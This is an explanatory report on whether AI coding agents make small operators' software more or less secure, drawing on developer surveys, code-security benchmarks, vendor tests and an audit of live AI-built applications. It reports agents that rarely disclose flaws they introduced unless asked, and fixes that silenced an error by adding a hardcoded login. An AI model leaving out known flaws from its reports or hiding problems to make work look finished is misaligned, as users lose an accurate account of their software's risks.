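# Whether AI coding assistance improves or degrades the security of small operators

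## Small operators, coding agents and what security requires

AI coding assistance is the use of language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write software. Early tools suggested the rest of a line while a programmer typed. Today a person can describe an application in ordinary English to a coding agent, an AI system that plans the work, edits files, runs commands and reports back. The agent will build the application and often put it online. Many people who build software this way work alone or in very small firms. They handle customers' names, phone numbers and payments, and usually nobody else looks at their code before customers use it. Evidence on whether AI help makes such software more or less secure is mixed, and much of it comes from artificial test problems that don't much resemble a small firm's website.

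"Small operator" here means a solo developer, freelancer or small firm that builds or runs software without dedicated security staff. They are a sizeable part of the trade. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), a yearly poll run by the question-and-answer site for programmers, 10.5% of the 21,115 people who answered a question about their employer's size worked alone, up from 3.9% a year earlier. Another 16.8% worked in organisations of fewer than 20 people. The rise in people working alone may partly reflect a change in how people describe the same job, because Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that the share who called themselves freelance, contract or self-employed hardly moved.

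### What larger firms have

In a well-run software company, a code change goes through several checks before it reaches customers. A second programmer reads it. Security staff decide how each kind of data should be protected, and occasionally try to break in themselves. A partly automated release check blocks any version that fails certain tests. After launch, monitoring records who did what, so that someone notices when one account downloads ten thousand customer records in an hour.

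The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), shows how much of this small firms lack. Only 21% of micro businesses, those with fewer than ten staff, had a formal plan for responding to an incident, against 76% of large businesses. Only 12% reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers, against 48% of large businesses. Among micro businesses, 43% required two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone), up from 35% the year before, and 44% had an outside cyber security provider. However, the survey covers bakeries as well as software firms, and a provider who looks after laptops and email may never open the source code of the firm's own website.

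The lack of a second reviewer matters more if the author checks code carelessly. Sonar, which has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells code-checking tools, reports that only 48% of developers always check AI-assisted code before committing it (saving it to the project's history). On a team, a colleague may still catch problems the author missed, but a freelancer has no one else to review the code.

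### A booking site built by one person

Suppose a freelancer with some technical knowledge but no security training builds a booking site for a physiotherapist. Customers make an account, pick a time, leave a phone number and a short note about what hurts, and pay a deposit by card. An agent writes nearly all of the site in a week or so, which is an ordinary pace. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) covers 9,041 open-source applications that their owners built almost entirely with Claude Code, an agent for programmers, or Lovable, a service that builds web applications from a chat. The median time from first to last recorded change was 8.4 days.

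When a customer logs in with an email address and password, the server has to look up the account and then compare the password with the stored one. Deng and colleagues found a live application whose server did the lookup but skipped the comparison. A comment in the code said that password verification would come later and that for now the server would "just log them in". Anyone who knew a customer's email address could log in as that customer. A flaw like this, which lets someone do what the software's owner did not intend to allow, is called a vulnerability. Honest customers would never notice it, because they type their own passwords.

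A booking site must stop logged-in customers from reading other people's bookings. On many such sites, the browser queries a hosted database directly, and a rule in the database, known as row-level security, returns a booking only if it belongs to the person asking. Without the rule, the "My bookings" page still shows a customer only her own bookings, because the page requests only those. But the query is sent from her computer, where she can change it to request everyone's. This problem occurred at scale on sites built with Lovable. CVE-2025-48757, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, describes sites whose row-level rules were so weak that attackers could read users' data without logging in.

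A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities in particular products. Lovable got one because thousands of sites depend on it. A site like the physiotherapist's, which nobody else installs, would almost never get one, however bad its flaws. CVE counts are therefore of limited use for learning about small operators.

The site also needs secrets, such as passwords, keys or tokens, that give access to a system. To take deposits, it holds a key to an account with a payment company. That key belongs on the server. If it ends up in code that visitors' browsers download, or in a public copy of the project, a stranger can use the account. One project in the sample of Deng and colleagues had an instruction file that told the agent to disguise an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and then publish it with the code.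 The agent did so. An agent that follows instructions faithfully does not protect against a bad instruction. Payments and calls to OpenAI work whether or not the key is safe.

The site also depends on code that neither the freelancer nor the agent wrote, such as a calendar widget, a date library or a login toolkit. These third-party packages typically run with the same access as the rest of the site, so a flaw in one can expose the whole site. Coding agents add another risk because models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for somebody to install it.

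Packages also need security updates after launch. Six months later, someone finds a vulnerability in the login toolkit, a CVE appears, and the toolkit's maintainers publish a fix. The freelancer has to hear about it, install the new version and check that bookings still work. Until then, the site is less safe than it was at launch, even though its code hasn't changed.

Security specialists classify such problems with the OWASP Top 10, a non-profit foundation's widely used list of the main web application security risks. The 2025 edition covers broken access control (missing or faulty checks on who may see or change something), injection (hostile input that the software runs as a command), authentication failures, cryptographic failures, misconfiguration, supply chain failures, insecure design, data integrity failures, poor logging and poor error handling. The skipped password comparison is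 an authentication failure, the missing database rule is broken access control, and stale and hostile packages are supply chain failures.

In each of these cases the site looks finished. The freelancer logs in, makes a booking and pays, and all three work. These tests cover only permitted actions, but security depends on the site blocking forbidden ones. To check that, the freelancer would have to log in as one customer and try to fetch another's booking, which few people think of doing on their own site.

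*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem from the builder's side. When the team gave an AI tool a loose description of a prototype, it proposed features nobody had asked for, and they soon felt close to a first release. Security tended to be left out, along with performance and reliability, because nobody had included them in the written requirements. The paper is an account of the team's own projects and contains no measurements, but it fits the booking site well.

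### From completing lines to building applications

These flaws are old, but people now see less of a site while it is being made. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) traces this change. Early editors completed single names from the open file. Around 2018 TabNine, and later GitHub Copilot, began to suggest whole functions. From late 2022 ChatGPT let people ask for code in plain language, and editors such as Cursor then gave the model access to the entire project. Agents such as Devin and Claude Code later ran commands and installed packages themselves, and app builders now publish the result as well.

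Jha and colleagues divide this range into six levels according to what the human still approves. At level 0, the developer accepts each suggestion before it enters the file. At level 2, the agent proposes edits across many files and the developer approves each set of changes. At level 3, the agent also runs commands, and the human approves either every command or only the risky ones. At level 4, the human sees only the outcome, and at level 5, the human sets policies under which the agent starts maintenance work on its own. The same product can run at several levels depending on its settings. A freelancer building the booking site at level 2 would at least have scrolled past the comment about adding password verification later, while one working at level 4 would see only a login page that appears to work.

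Vibe coding is the extreme case. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 for accepting AI-written code with little inspection or understanding, and people now also use it for nearly any programming by conversation. The narrow sense, building software by describing it to an agent and accepting the code with little or no review, is the useful one for security because the danger comes from the missing review. Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone reviewed the code. Deng and colleagues call an application vibe-coded if AI made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines, which shows who wrote the code but not whether anyone read it.

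Many experiments depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and checks. It includes files of standing instructions, the selection of code the model reads, the commands it may run, and the tests whose results go back to it. Two agents with the same model can produce quite different sites if their harnesses differ. A harness could supply the release check that the freelancer lacks by blocking publication until a test shows that one customer cannot fetch another's booking.

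Most programmers now use AI tools. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share of developers using them at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Agents spread later and faster. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use of agents at work rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by a maker of programming software, reports higher use for May to July 2026, with 90% using agents at least weekly and 68% daily. The two companies asked different people different questions, which probably explains much of the gap.

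Developers who use AI do not necessarily hand everything over to it. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers reported that agents wrote about 47% of their code outright, and some 22% relied on agents for more than four-fifths of it. These self-reports are rough, since the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%. Only 20% of the AI users in the Stack Overflow poll used AI to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, so for most of them it helps write the site but has little part in keeping it patched.

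All of these figures pool small firms with large ones, and JetBrains counts only people with technical job titles, so a physiotherapist who built her own booking site would not be counted. Public code gives a closer view. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It found traces of agents in about 72% of 12,794 projects started after August 2025 and in 26% of older projects. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives a lower figure of 15 to 19% for GitHub projects in October 2025.

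Team size made little difference among the new projects, with files left behind by agents appearing in 55% to 64% of them at every team size. Among older projects, the largest teams were about twice as likely as the smallest to have these files. The sample excludes projects with fewer than 100 commits or 10 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), so it misses most private business sites. There may be many of these, since Lovable reported eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026.

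### Four ways to count the damage

"Less secure" can mean at least four things, and people who disagree about AI coding are often talking about different ones. Studies also count different things. Many count scanner findings, which are possible flaws that an automated tool reports and that nobody has yet shown to be exploitable. Waseem and colleagues ran a scanner over seven small prototypes and got 970 findings. The largest prototype had 6,000 lines, so that is at least 23 findings per thousand lines. Deng and colleagues, who had two reviewers confirm every flaw, found 0.41 per thousand lines in 200 live applications. Their automated audits had produced 11,150 raw reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 distinct candidates, of which 1,186 held up when checked.

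Flaws per line is the measure that laboratory tests come closest to, and flaws per application is nearer to what a customer faces. The confirmed flaws of Deng and colleagues show how far the two can part:

| Lines of code | Applications | Flaws per application | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000–8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000–20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
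| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

By the line, the largest applications are about four times as clean as the smallest. By the application, they are nearly six times as bad. An agent that pads the booking site with features and verbose code could improve the first number while giving an attacker more ways in. (The table has no human-written applications in it, so it cannot show whether AI raised or lowered either figure.)

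Flaws per operator counts the flaws in everything one person is responsible for. If a freelancer who could build one site a year by hand now builds four with an agent, flaws per site must fall by three-quarters to keep the yearly total the same. That could happen, but a reduction of one-third, which would look impressive in a test of generated code, would leave the freelancer with more than twice as many flaws to manage and no more time to manage them.

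The other counts are meant to indicate harm to customers, but they track it only loosely. Harm depends on what data the site holds, whether anyone attacks it, and how soon the operator notices. One missing database rule on a site with 3,000 customers' medical complaints can do more damage than a dozen flaws in a site nobody visits. Harm can also fall while the number of flaws stays the same, for instance if an agent helps the freelancer install an urgent update the same evening. The breach rates that small firms report are not much of a guide either, since most of those incidents are phishing emails unrelated to the firm's code. Whether the physiotherapist's customers are worse off depends on where their details would otherwise have been, perhaps with an established booking service or in a paper diary at the front desk.

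## Laboratory tests of the code that models write

To find out whether a model writes secure code, researchers give it a programming task that has both a safe and an unsafe solution, usually without mentioning security. For the physiotherapist's site, the task might be a function that looks up bookings by surname. The unsafe solution pastes whatever the customer typed into the text of a database command, so someone who types a fragment of database code into the surname box can read the whole table. Programmers call this flaw SQL injection, after the language used to query databases. The safe solution passes the surname separately from the command, so the database never treats it as code. Both versions return the same bookings for an ordinary surname, so researchers have to test security separately from whether the code works.

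### Scanners and exploits

Some researchers score the code with a scanner, which looks for dangerous patterns without running the code. A scanner is inexpensive and can work on a fragment of a program, but it may flag a harmless line, and it has trouble detecting a missing check.

Other researchers run the finished software and attack it. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) do this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* to test for path traversal, a flaw that lets a visitor reach files outside the folder an application is meant to use. They plant a marker file on the server, send requests with disguised file paths, and record a flaw only if the application returns the marker or writes the attacker's content where it shouldn't. A successful attack proves the flaw is real, but a failed one rules out very little, so scores from these tests set an upper limit on how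 secure the code is.

Researchers also need to test whether the code works, since a function that does nothing has no vulnerabilities. Early studies skipped this. In the best known, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 short, unfinished programs, each inviting a particular well-known weakness. Copilot produced 1,689 completed programs, and about 40% were vulnerable, according to an automated scanner in most cases. That figure applies to a 2021 line-completion tool on tasks the researchers chose because they are easy to get wrong, though people still quote it as if it described AI code in general.

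### Veracode's series

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has run a similar test several times since July 2025. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. In each task, the model completes one function from a comment describing what the function should do, and Veracode's own scanner checks the code.

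The four flaw types are SQL injection, weak cryptography (such as protecting data with an outdated method), cross-site scripting and log injection. Cross-site scripting happens when a site displays text from one person in a way that lets it run as code in someone else's browser. For example, a customer could put a script in the "what hurts" box, and it would run when the physiotherapist opened the booking. In log injection, unfiltered text from a visitor ends up in the site's logs, where it can create false entries.

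Across all models and tasks, 55% of the results in spring 2026 were free of the flaw under test. More than 95% were valid code, meaning only that they compiled. Veracode describes the difference as a gap between code that works and code that works securely, but it did not test whether the functions did their job, so the 55% may include some that lack the flaw but don't work.

The average was 56% in July 2026, according to Underhill (2026), in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain of the series, to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73%. The results by flaw type hardly moved:

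| Flaw type | Secure, spring 2026 | Secure, July 2026 | Secure, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 13% |

These figures don't fit the headline. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post by a developer who uses Claude Code, averages the 18 models on the October leaderboard and gets 62.1%. The four flaw types average only 50.4%, and the four languages 52.9%. Vonk wonders whether some categories contain more tasks than others, but that would not explain the gap if Veracode kept the spring design, which has equal numbers in every category. More likely, the breakdowns pool a different set of models, perhaps all those Veracode has ever tested, in which case the table is of little use for judging the newest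 ones.

With four equal categories, a model that never made a mistake on SQL injection or cryptography would score 50% from those two alone. To reach 73%, it must also get an average of at least 46% of the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks right. So if the categories are equal, the two leaders avoid those two flaws far more often than the 18% and 13% in the table.

The size of the October gain is also uncertain. Veracode compared 18 models with a July group of 11, so part of the rise may come from testing different models. The press release gives the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. On an 80-task test, one percentage point is less than one task. The best score has therefore barely moved in a year, although the average model on the leaderboard has improved.

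The average is also misleading for small operators because it includes Java, which scored 31% in October, while the other three languages scored between 57% and 64%. A freelancer's booking site is much more likely to use JavaScript or Python than Java. Without Java, the language average rises from 53% to about 60%.

More seriously, Veracode's test would miss every flaw in the booking site described earlier, from the skipped password comparison to the outdated login toolkit, because none of them belongs to the four types it covers. A test of single functions would be unlikely to reveal them anyway, since most depend on how the parts of a site fit together. The test may also overstate the risk of cross-site scripting. Modern web frameworks neutralise visitors' text by default, as Vonk points out, but a model completing one isolated function may not have that protection.

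### Tests that also require working code

University researchers have built harder tests that score function and security together. In *BaxBench* (2025), Vero, Mündler and colleagues gave models 392 tasks that involved writing the server side of a small application from a specification, then ran functional tests and exploits against the programs. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, produced a working program for 62% of the tasks. On average, the researchers could break into about half of the working programs each model wrote.

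*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SusVibes, which tests coding agents on additions to existing software. The researchers found vulnerabilities that the developers of open-source Python projects had fixed. For each one, they went back to the version before the fix, removed the whole feature that contained the vulnerability, and had a model write a request for it that described what the feature should do but left out security. An agent then had to write the feature again. The researchers scored its code with the project's own functional tests and the security tests that the developers had added with their fix. They kept a task only if the version before the fix passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both.

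The finished benchmark has 186 tasks. On average, the reference solution changes 175 lines in a project of 236,000. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in a harness called SWE-agent, produced working code for 106 tasks (57.0%), and 22 of those solutions (11.8% of all tasks) were also secure. The other 84 contained the flaw, so about 79% of the working code was insecure. For a freelancer who accepts any feature that works, 79% is the relevant number, because the 11.8% is a share of all tasks, including those the agent failed to finish, and a freelancer would notice those failures.

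These rates apply only to features that are easy to get wrong. A human developer introduced a vulnerability in each one, so the original human code would score zero for security. A freelancer who asks for ten ordinary features won't get eight vulnerabilities. But many of the features a small site needs, such as logins and file uploads, are easy to get wrong.

The flaws also vary in seriousness. One task involved a password check in Django, a popular Python toolkit for building websites. For accounts with no usable password, the secure version runs a dummy comparison so that every reply takes about the same time. The agent's version replied immediately for those accounts, so an attacker could work out which usernames exist by timing the replies. This flaw is much less serious than a login that accepts any password.

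Endor Labs, another security company, runs newer agents on SusVibes tasks. The results in Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, date from June and include these (the last column follows from the other two):

| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 80% |
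| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 64% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |

GPT-5.5 in Cursor had the highest share of solutions that were both working and secure, but the same model in Codex left flaws in a smaller share of its working solutions. Compagna excluded solutions in which the agent had recovered the published fix, usually by remembering it from training. Counting them would have inflated the models' results.

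The scores are somewhat unstable. Zhao and colleagues scored Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent at 11.8%, while Endor Labs scored it at 7.8%. In March, Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 17.3%, and a revised scoring method later raised the same run to 21.8%. Differences of a few points between models in the table therefore mean little, but the gap between working code and secure code is much larger than these variations.

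SecureVibeBench has a similar design and result. It contains 105 tasks drawn from vulnerabilities that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found by feeding malformed input to open-source software. The best of five agents produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks, according to NameOcean's *The Reality Check Week*. The benchmark's tasks are in C and C++ and typically concern memory-handling errors that a booking site written in JavaScript can't have in its own code, so SusVibes is the better guide for small operators.

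### Building whole applications

A few security companies have had agents build entire applications, which comes closest to what a freelancer does. In late 2025 Tenzai, a start-up that sells automated attack testing, had Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Replit and Devin each build the same three applications. It found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 results, an average of 4.6 each. None was an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw. This contrasts sharply with Veracode's 15% to 18% on cross-site scripting and suggests that a whole application built on a modern framework gets protections that an isolated function lacks.

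The agents did badly where the right answer depended on the application. All five built a link-preview feature that let an attacker make the server fetch addresses the attacker chose, including private ones. Some of the shops they built accepted orders for negative quantities.

DryRun, which sells an AI code reviewer, had three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini) add features one at a time to two applications, a family website for tracking children's allergies and an online racing game. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that 26 of the 30 sets of changes contained at least one vulnerability. All three agents introduced broken access control in both applications, mostly through sensitive or destructive operations that anyone could call without logging in. In the game, the server accepted scores and balances from the player's computer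 without checking them.

DryRun's total of 143 issues is weaker evidence. It comes from 38 scans, 30 of them for sets of changes. The other eight appear to be the full scans at the start and end of the project. If so, the total counts some flaws more than once and includes nine that were in the family website before any agent changed it. The final scans found between six and 13 issues per application, and Codex left the family website with eight, one fewer than it started with. DryRun did all of the scoring with its own product, and nobody has shown that each finding is exploitable.

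Tenzai and DryRun found much the same pattern of flaws, which is more informative than the count. Agents avoid flaws that have the same fix in every application. For example, passing the surname separately from the database query is safe in any application, models have seen thousands of examples of it, and many frameworks do it automatically. Access rules have no standard form because they depend on the organization. An agent has to guess whether a clinic's receptionist may read the note about what hurts, unless somebody tells it.

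Agents also fail to connect parts that they have written correctly. In every finished version of the racing game, ordinary requests went through a working login check, but the live connection that carries messages continuously between player and server bypassed it. The agents also wrote code to limit how many requests one visitor can make, and none of them switched it on. Somebody reading either file alone would see a sound security measure. A scanner that looks for dangerous lines would also find nothing wrong, so scanner-based tests probably understate this kind of flaw.

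DryRun used agents and models that were some months old by late 2026, and the three products differ in harness as well as model. Neither company's test can rank the products, because each covered only two or three applications per agent. Both tests found faulty login and access checks in software that otherwise worked, and so did Deng and colleagues in live applications, where people confirmed the flaws.

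### Copying flaws already in the code

Most of these tests treat each task separately, but a freelancer keeps adding to the same site. If an early feature is insecure, the agent reads its code when writing the next one. Sun and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested whether the flaw spreads to new code. They gave agents the same task several times and changed only the security of the project's existing code.

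In the first experiment, agents wrote a new web application in a folder next to up to five finished ones. The new application did not depend on the others, and the instructions did not mention them. Each agent completed 96 tasks under three conditions: with no neighbouring applications, with secure ones, and with insecure ones. On average, insecure neighbours lowered the share of applications that both worked and were secure by 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most affected, with a gap of 12.5 points between secure and insecure neighbours.

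The effect was much larger when agents had to fill in missing code inside real C and C++ projects. The test used 20 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project had the relevant safety check. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the target flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code had the check and in 42% when it didn't. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average gap was 35.4 percentage points.

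It is unclear which number is closer to a small operator's case. The web applications resemble what a freelancer builds, but the agent could ignore the neighbouring code. The C and C++ tasks are a better match in that respect, because a freelancer who asks for a "cancel booking" button needs code that fits the existing booking code. Sun and colleagues suggest that this dependence on surrounding code explains the larger effect. That is plausible, but nobody has isolated it, and the two experiments also differ in language, type of flaw and scoring. If the explanation is correct, a model adding a "cancel booking" page to an application whose "view booking" page lacks an ownership check could easily omit the check again.

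Agents mostly copied flaws that were relevant to the new task. Nearby code with unrelated weaknesses had small and inconsistent effects. Telling agents to be careful reduced the copying but did not end it. Agents also copy good code, so a freelancer who gets the first access check right, or pays someone to do so, probably improves the features that follow.

When the researchers asked three of the agents to review insecure code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. When the researchers asked why they had written it that way, about 77% of the explanations cited similar code elsewhere in the project. But the agents rarely mentioned the flaw unless asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of it in 11.8% of its final messages about insecure code, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

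### Whether newer models write safer code

Security companies ran much of this research, and each sells something that the findings recommend. Veracode, for example, concludes that a mid-priced model with its scanner beats a top model without one. Checkmarx, which sells similar tools, paid for Ilya Kabanov's study of four models from 2026, but says it had no part in designing the tests or drawing the conclusions. These interests probably influence which flaws a company tests for and how alarming its headlines are. They do not explain the main result, because the university tests show at least as wide a gap between working and secure code.

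Kabanov's results, reported by Lagonsin (2026) in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, show that models have improved unevenly. The newest four solved 83% to 95% of tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and were free of the flaw. Sometimes a model wrote the right defence in its plan and then left it out of the code, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that agents can recognise flaws they have just introduced.

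Newer models write safer code by one measure. On the SusVibes tasks, the share of working code with a flaw fell from 86% for Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent to 72% for GPT-5.5 in Cursor. Endor Labs did not rescore the older run with its revised method, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came out after those results and may well do better.

But an operator who checks only whether a feature works may still end up with more flawed features. Out of 100 such requests, the older agent delivered 55 working features, 8 secure and 47 flawed, while the newer one delivered 85, 24 secure and 61 flawed. The older agent's failures gave some accidental protection, since a feature that doesn't work rarely goes live, at least until the operator tries again and gets a version that does.

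## Audits of applications already in use

Laboratory tests show what agents do with requests that researchers wrote. To learn what operators end up with, researchers have to find applications that people built with AI and put online, then check them for flaws. Studies that cover more applications usually reveal less about each one. Deng and colleagues have looked most closely, and the skipped password comparison and the Caesar cipher described earlier come from their audit. Security companies have scanned many more applications from the outside, and academic groups have searched public code for files that programmers credited to AI.

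### From 9,041 projects to 1,186 flaws

Deng and colleagues found their 9,041 applications by searching GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project. About 96% were web applications. The median application had 8,254 lines of code in 100 files. Projects started and finished within a day had a median pace equivalent to 316 commits per day, which leaves little time to read the code.

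Only 984 of the 8,695 web applications had a working link to a live site. The researchers audited 200 live applications, which were similar in size to those in the whole collection (54% had more than 8,000 lines). Nine in ten of the audited applications had a flaw, but the picture caption in Mawson's *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (2026) applies that result to all of the more than 9,000 applications. Nobody audited the rest, and most may never have gone live.

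Two AI auditors, one of them Claude Code, independently examined each application and reported possible flaws. Two of the researchers then checked each distinct flaw, including against the live website, and counted it only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it. They rated its severity with OWASP's method, which weighs how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. The two researchers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

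Having Claude Code audit applications it wrote could undercount flaws, because a model that overlooks a security rule while writing code may overlook it again while reviewing. Human confirmation removes false alarms but can't find flaws that neither auditor reported. However, two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the projects without seeing the audit reports and found nothing the auditors had missed, so a large undercount is unlikely.

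The choice of projects is harder to correct for. All of them are open source, whereas a freelancer working for a paying client would normally keep the code private. A client's site might get more care than a hobby project because customers depend on it, or less because no outsider will read the code and complain. A working link also doesn't show that anybody uses the application, and some of these sites are probably demonstrations with no customers to harm.

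### What was wrong with them

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed vulnerability, and the median among those 182 was six. The average across all 200 was 5.9, not far from the average of 4.6 that Tenzai found in applications it had agents build for a test.

Most of the flaws were serious. The researchers rated 18% critical, 47% high, 25% medium and 9% low, which works out at nearly four critical or high flaws per application. They also sorted the flaws by OWASP category:

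| Class of flaw | Confirmed flaws | Share of all flaws | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 28.6% | 64.0% |
| Injection | 199 | 16.8% | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 9.4% | 36.5% |
| Misconfiguration | 108 | 9.1% | 36.5% |
| Supply chain failures | 73 | 6.2% | 28.0% |
| Poor logging | 64 | 5.4% | 28.5% |
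| Insecure design | 62 | 5.2% | 25.0% |
| Poor error handling | 41 | 3.5% | 16.0% |
| Data integrity failures | 12 | 1.0% | 6.0% |

Broken access control ranks first, which is consistent with the tests by Tenzai and DryRun. About three-quarters of these flaws were in code that runs on the server, where access has to be checked.

The injection figure is more surprising. More than half of the live applications had some form of injection, split almost evenly between server code and browser code, whereas Tenzai found no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting. The breadth of OWASP's category explains part of the difference. Another part may be that a framework neutralises text only when the code passes the text through it. In one confirmed case, the code wrote a reply from an outside source straight into the page, so any script in the reply would run in the visitor's browser. A single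 page like that can leave an application open to attack even if every other page uses the safe method.

The overall density quoted earlier, 0.41 confirmed flaws per thousand lines, understates the density in smaller applications because the 24 largest contain nearly half of the audited lines but only a quarter of the flaws. The physiotherapist's booking site would plausibly fall in the group of 5,000 to 8,000 lines, which averaged about four flaws per application.

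### How the flaws got in

For each flaw, two of the researchers separately read the code, the comments around it and the history of changes, and wrote a label for how it had arisen. They then merged the labels until no new kinds appeared. The result was eight failure modes in three classes. Memory defects occur when the project loses track of a security task, objective defects when getting something to work takes priority over keeping it safe, and knowledge defects when the agent, the user or both fail to recognise what security requires. (The 62% in the table follows from the paper's other figures.)

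| Class | Failure mode | Flaws | Share of all flaws | Critical or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Protection not applied everywhere | 110 | 9.3% | 66% |
| Memory | Temporary code never finished | 50 | 4.2% | 90% |
| Objective | Design meant for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% | 79% |
| Objective | Bug fix that weakened security | 100 | 8.4% | 77% |
| Knowledge | Unstated security rule | 658 | 55.5% | 58% |
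| Knowledge | Step left to the user | 72 | 6.1% | 67% |
| Knowledge | Invented technical detail | 13 | 1.1% | 62% |
| Knowledge | Insecure instruction | 9 | 0.8% | 100% |

The most common memory defect is a protection that covers only part of the application. In one project, the agent added a key check to a new group of server functions but left 11 older ones, including one that transcribes audio, open to anyone. New code can also bypass a check that the rest of the application uses, as the live connection did in the racing game from DryRun's test.

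The skipped password comparison is an example of temporary code that nobody finished. There were only 50 such flaws, but 90% were critical or high severity, because people tend to postpone the login or the permission check. They are also among the easiest to look for, since most come with a comment such as "TODO" or "for now". A freelancer with no security training could search the code for those words before launch.

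Objective defects often look like reasonable shortcuts. One application stored visitors' access tokens for an outside service in the browser and "encrypted" them with base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse in seconds. A comment in the code said this was for the demo. In another project, the login supplied by Supabase, a hosted database service, was producing an error. The fix was to add a second login route that accepted a fixed username and password written into the public code. This removed the error, so the problem looked solved to the owner.

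Invented technical details were rare, accounting for 13 flaws. One application called an encryption function that does not exist in Node, the program that runs its JavaScript on the server. The call failed, the error handling hid the failure, and the application kept storing secrets without effective encryption. Deng and colleagues point out that most such inventions break something visible, so somebody fixes them, and only the few that fail silently survive.

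### Rules that nobody stated

More than half of the flaws (658 of 1,186) broke a necessary security rule that the request had never mentioned. These flaws were slightly less serious on average than the others, but they still made up about half of those rated critical or high. The most common types were broken access control and injection, where one missing rule can affect many pages.

The rules are ordinary ones about scrambling passwords before storing them, checking visitors' input before using it in a command or a page, and making the server enforce permissions. A freelancer who asks for a login page does not specify that the passwords must be scrambled. Experienced programmers follow such rules without being told, and an agent sometimes does, but the page looks the same when it doesn't.

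Zhao and colleagues also left security out of the requests in the SusVibes tests, but they used features that are easy to get wrong, so the omission might have mattered less outside the laboratory. The audit suggests that the omission is the largest single source of flaws in live applications too.

"Knowledge defect" is a loose name for these flaws, many of which are better described as cases where the agent knew the rule and did not apply it. A model that can explain password scrambling has the knowledge in the usual sense. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested could usually spot their own flaws when asked. When Deng and colleagues re-ran 70 of the original tasks, just adding that the result should be ready for production reduced the flaws considerably.

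Deng and colleagues suggest that harness makers turn recurring requirements, such as server-side permission checks, into rules that the harness enforces at every stage. That would help with requirements that hold for nearly every website, but the physiotherapist's clinic would still have to specify who may read what.

The 55.5% is probably too high, because the researchers had the code and its history but generally not the conversation that produced it. If a freelancer typed "skip the login for now" into a chat window and nothing in the project recorded it, the flaw would look like an unstated rule. The paper acknowledges this problem for insecure instructions, of which it could count only the nine that survived in a file or a comment. Unfinished work that the agent never marked with a comment would presumably be misclassified in the same way. Nobody knows how many of the 658 belong elsewhere,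 but even if a third did, unstated rules would still be the largest group by a wide margin.

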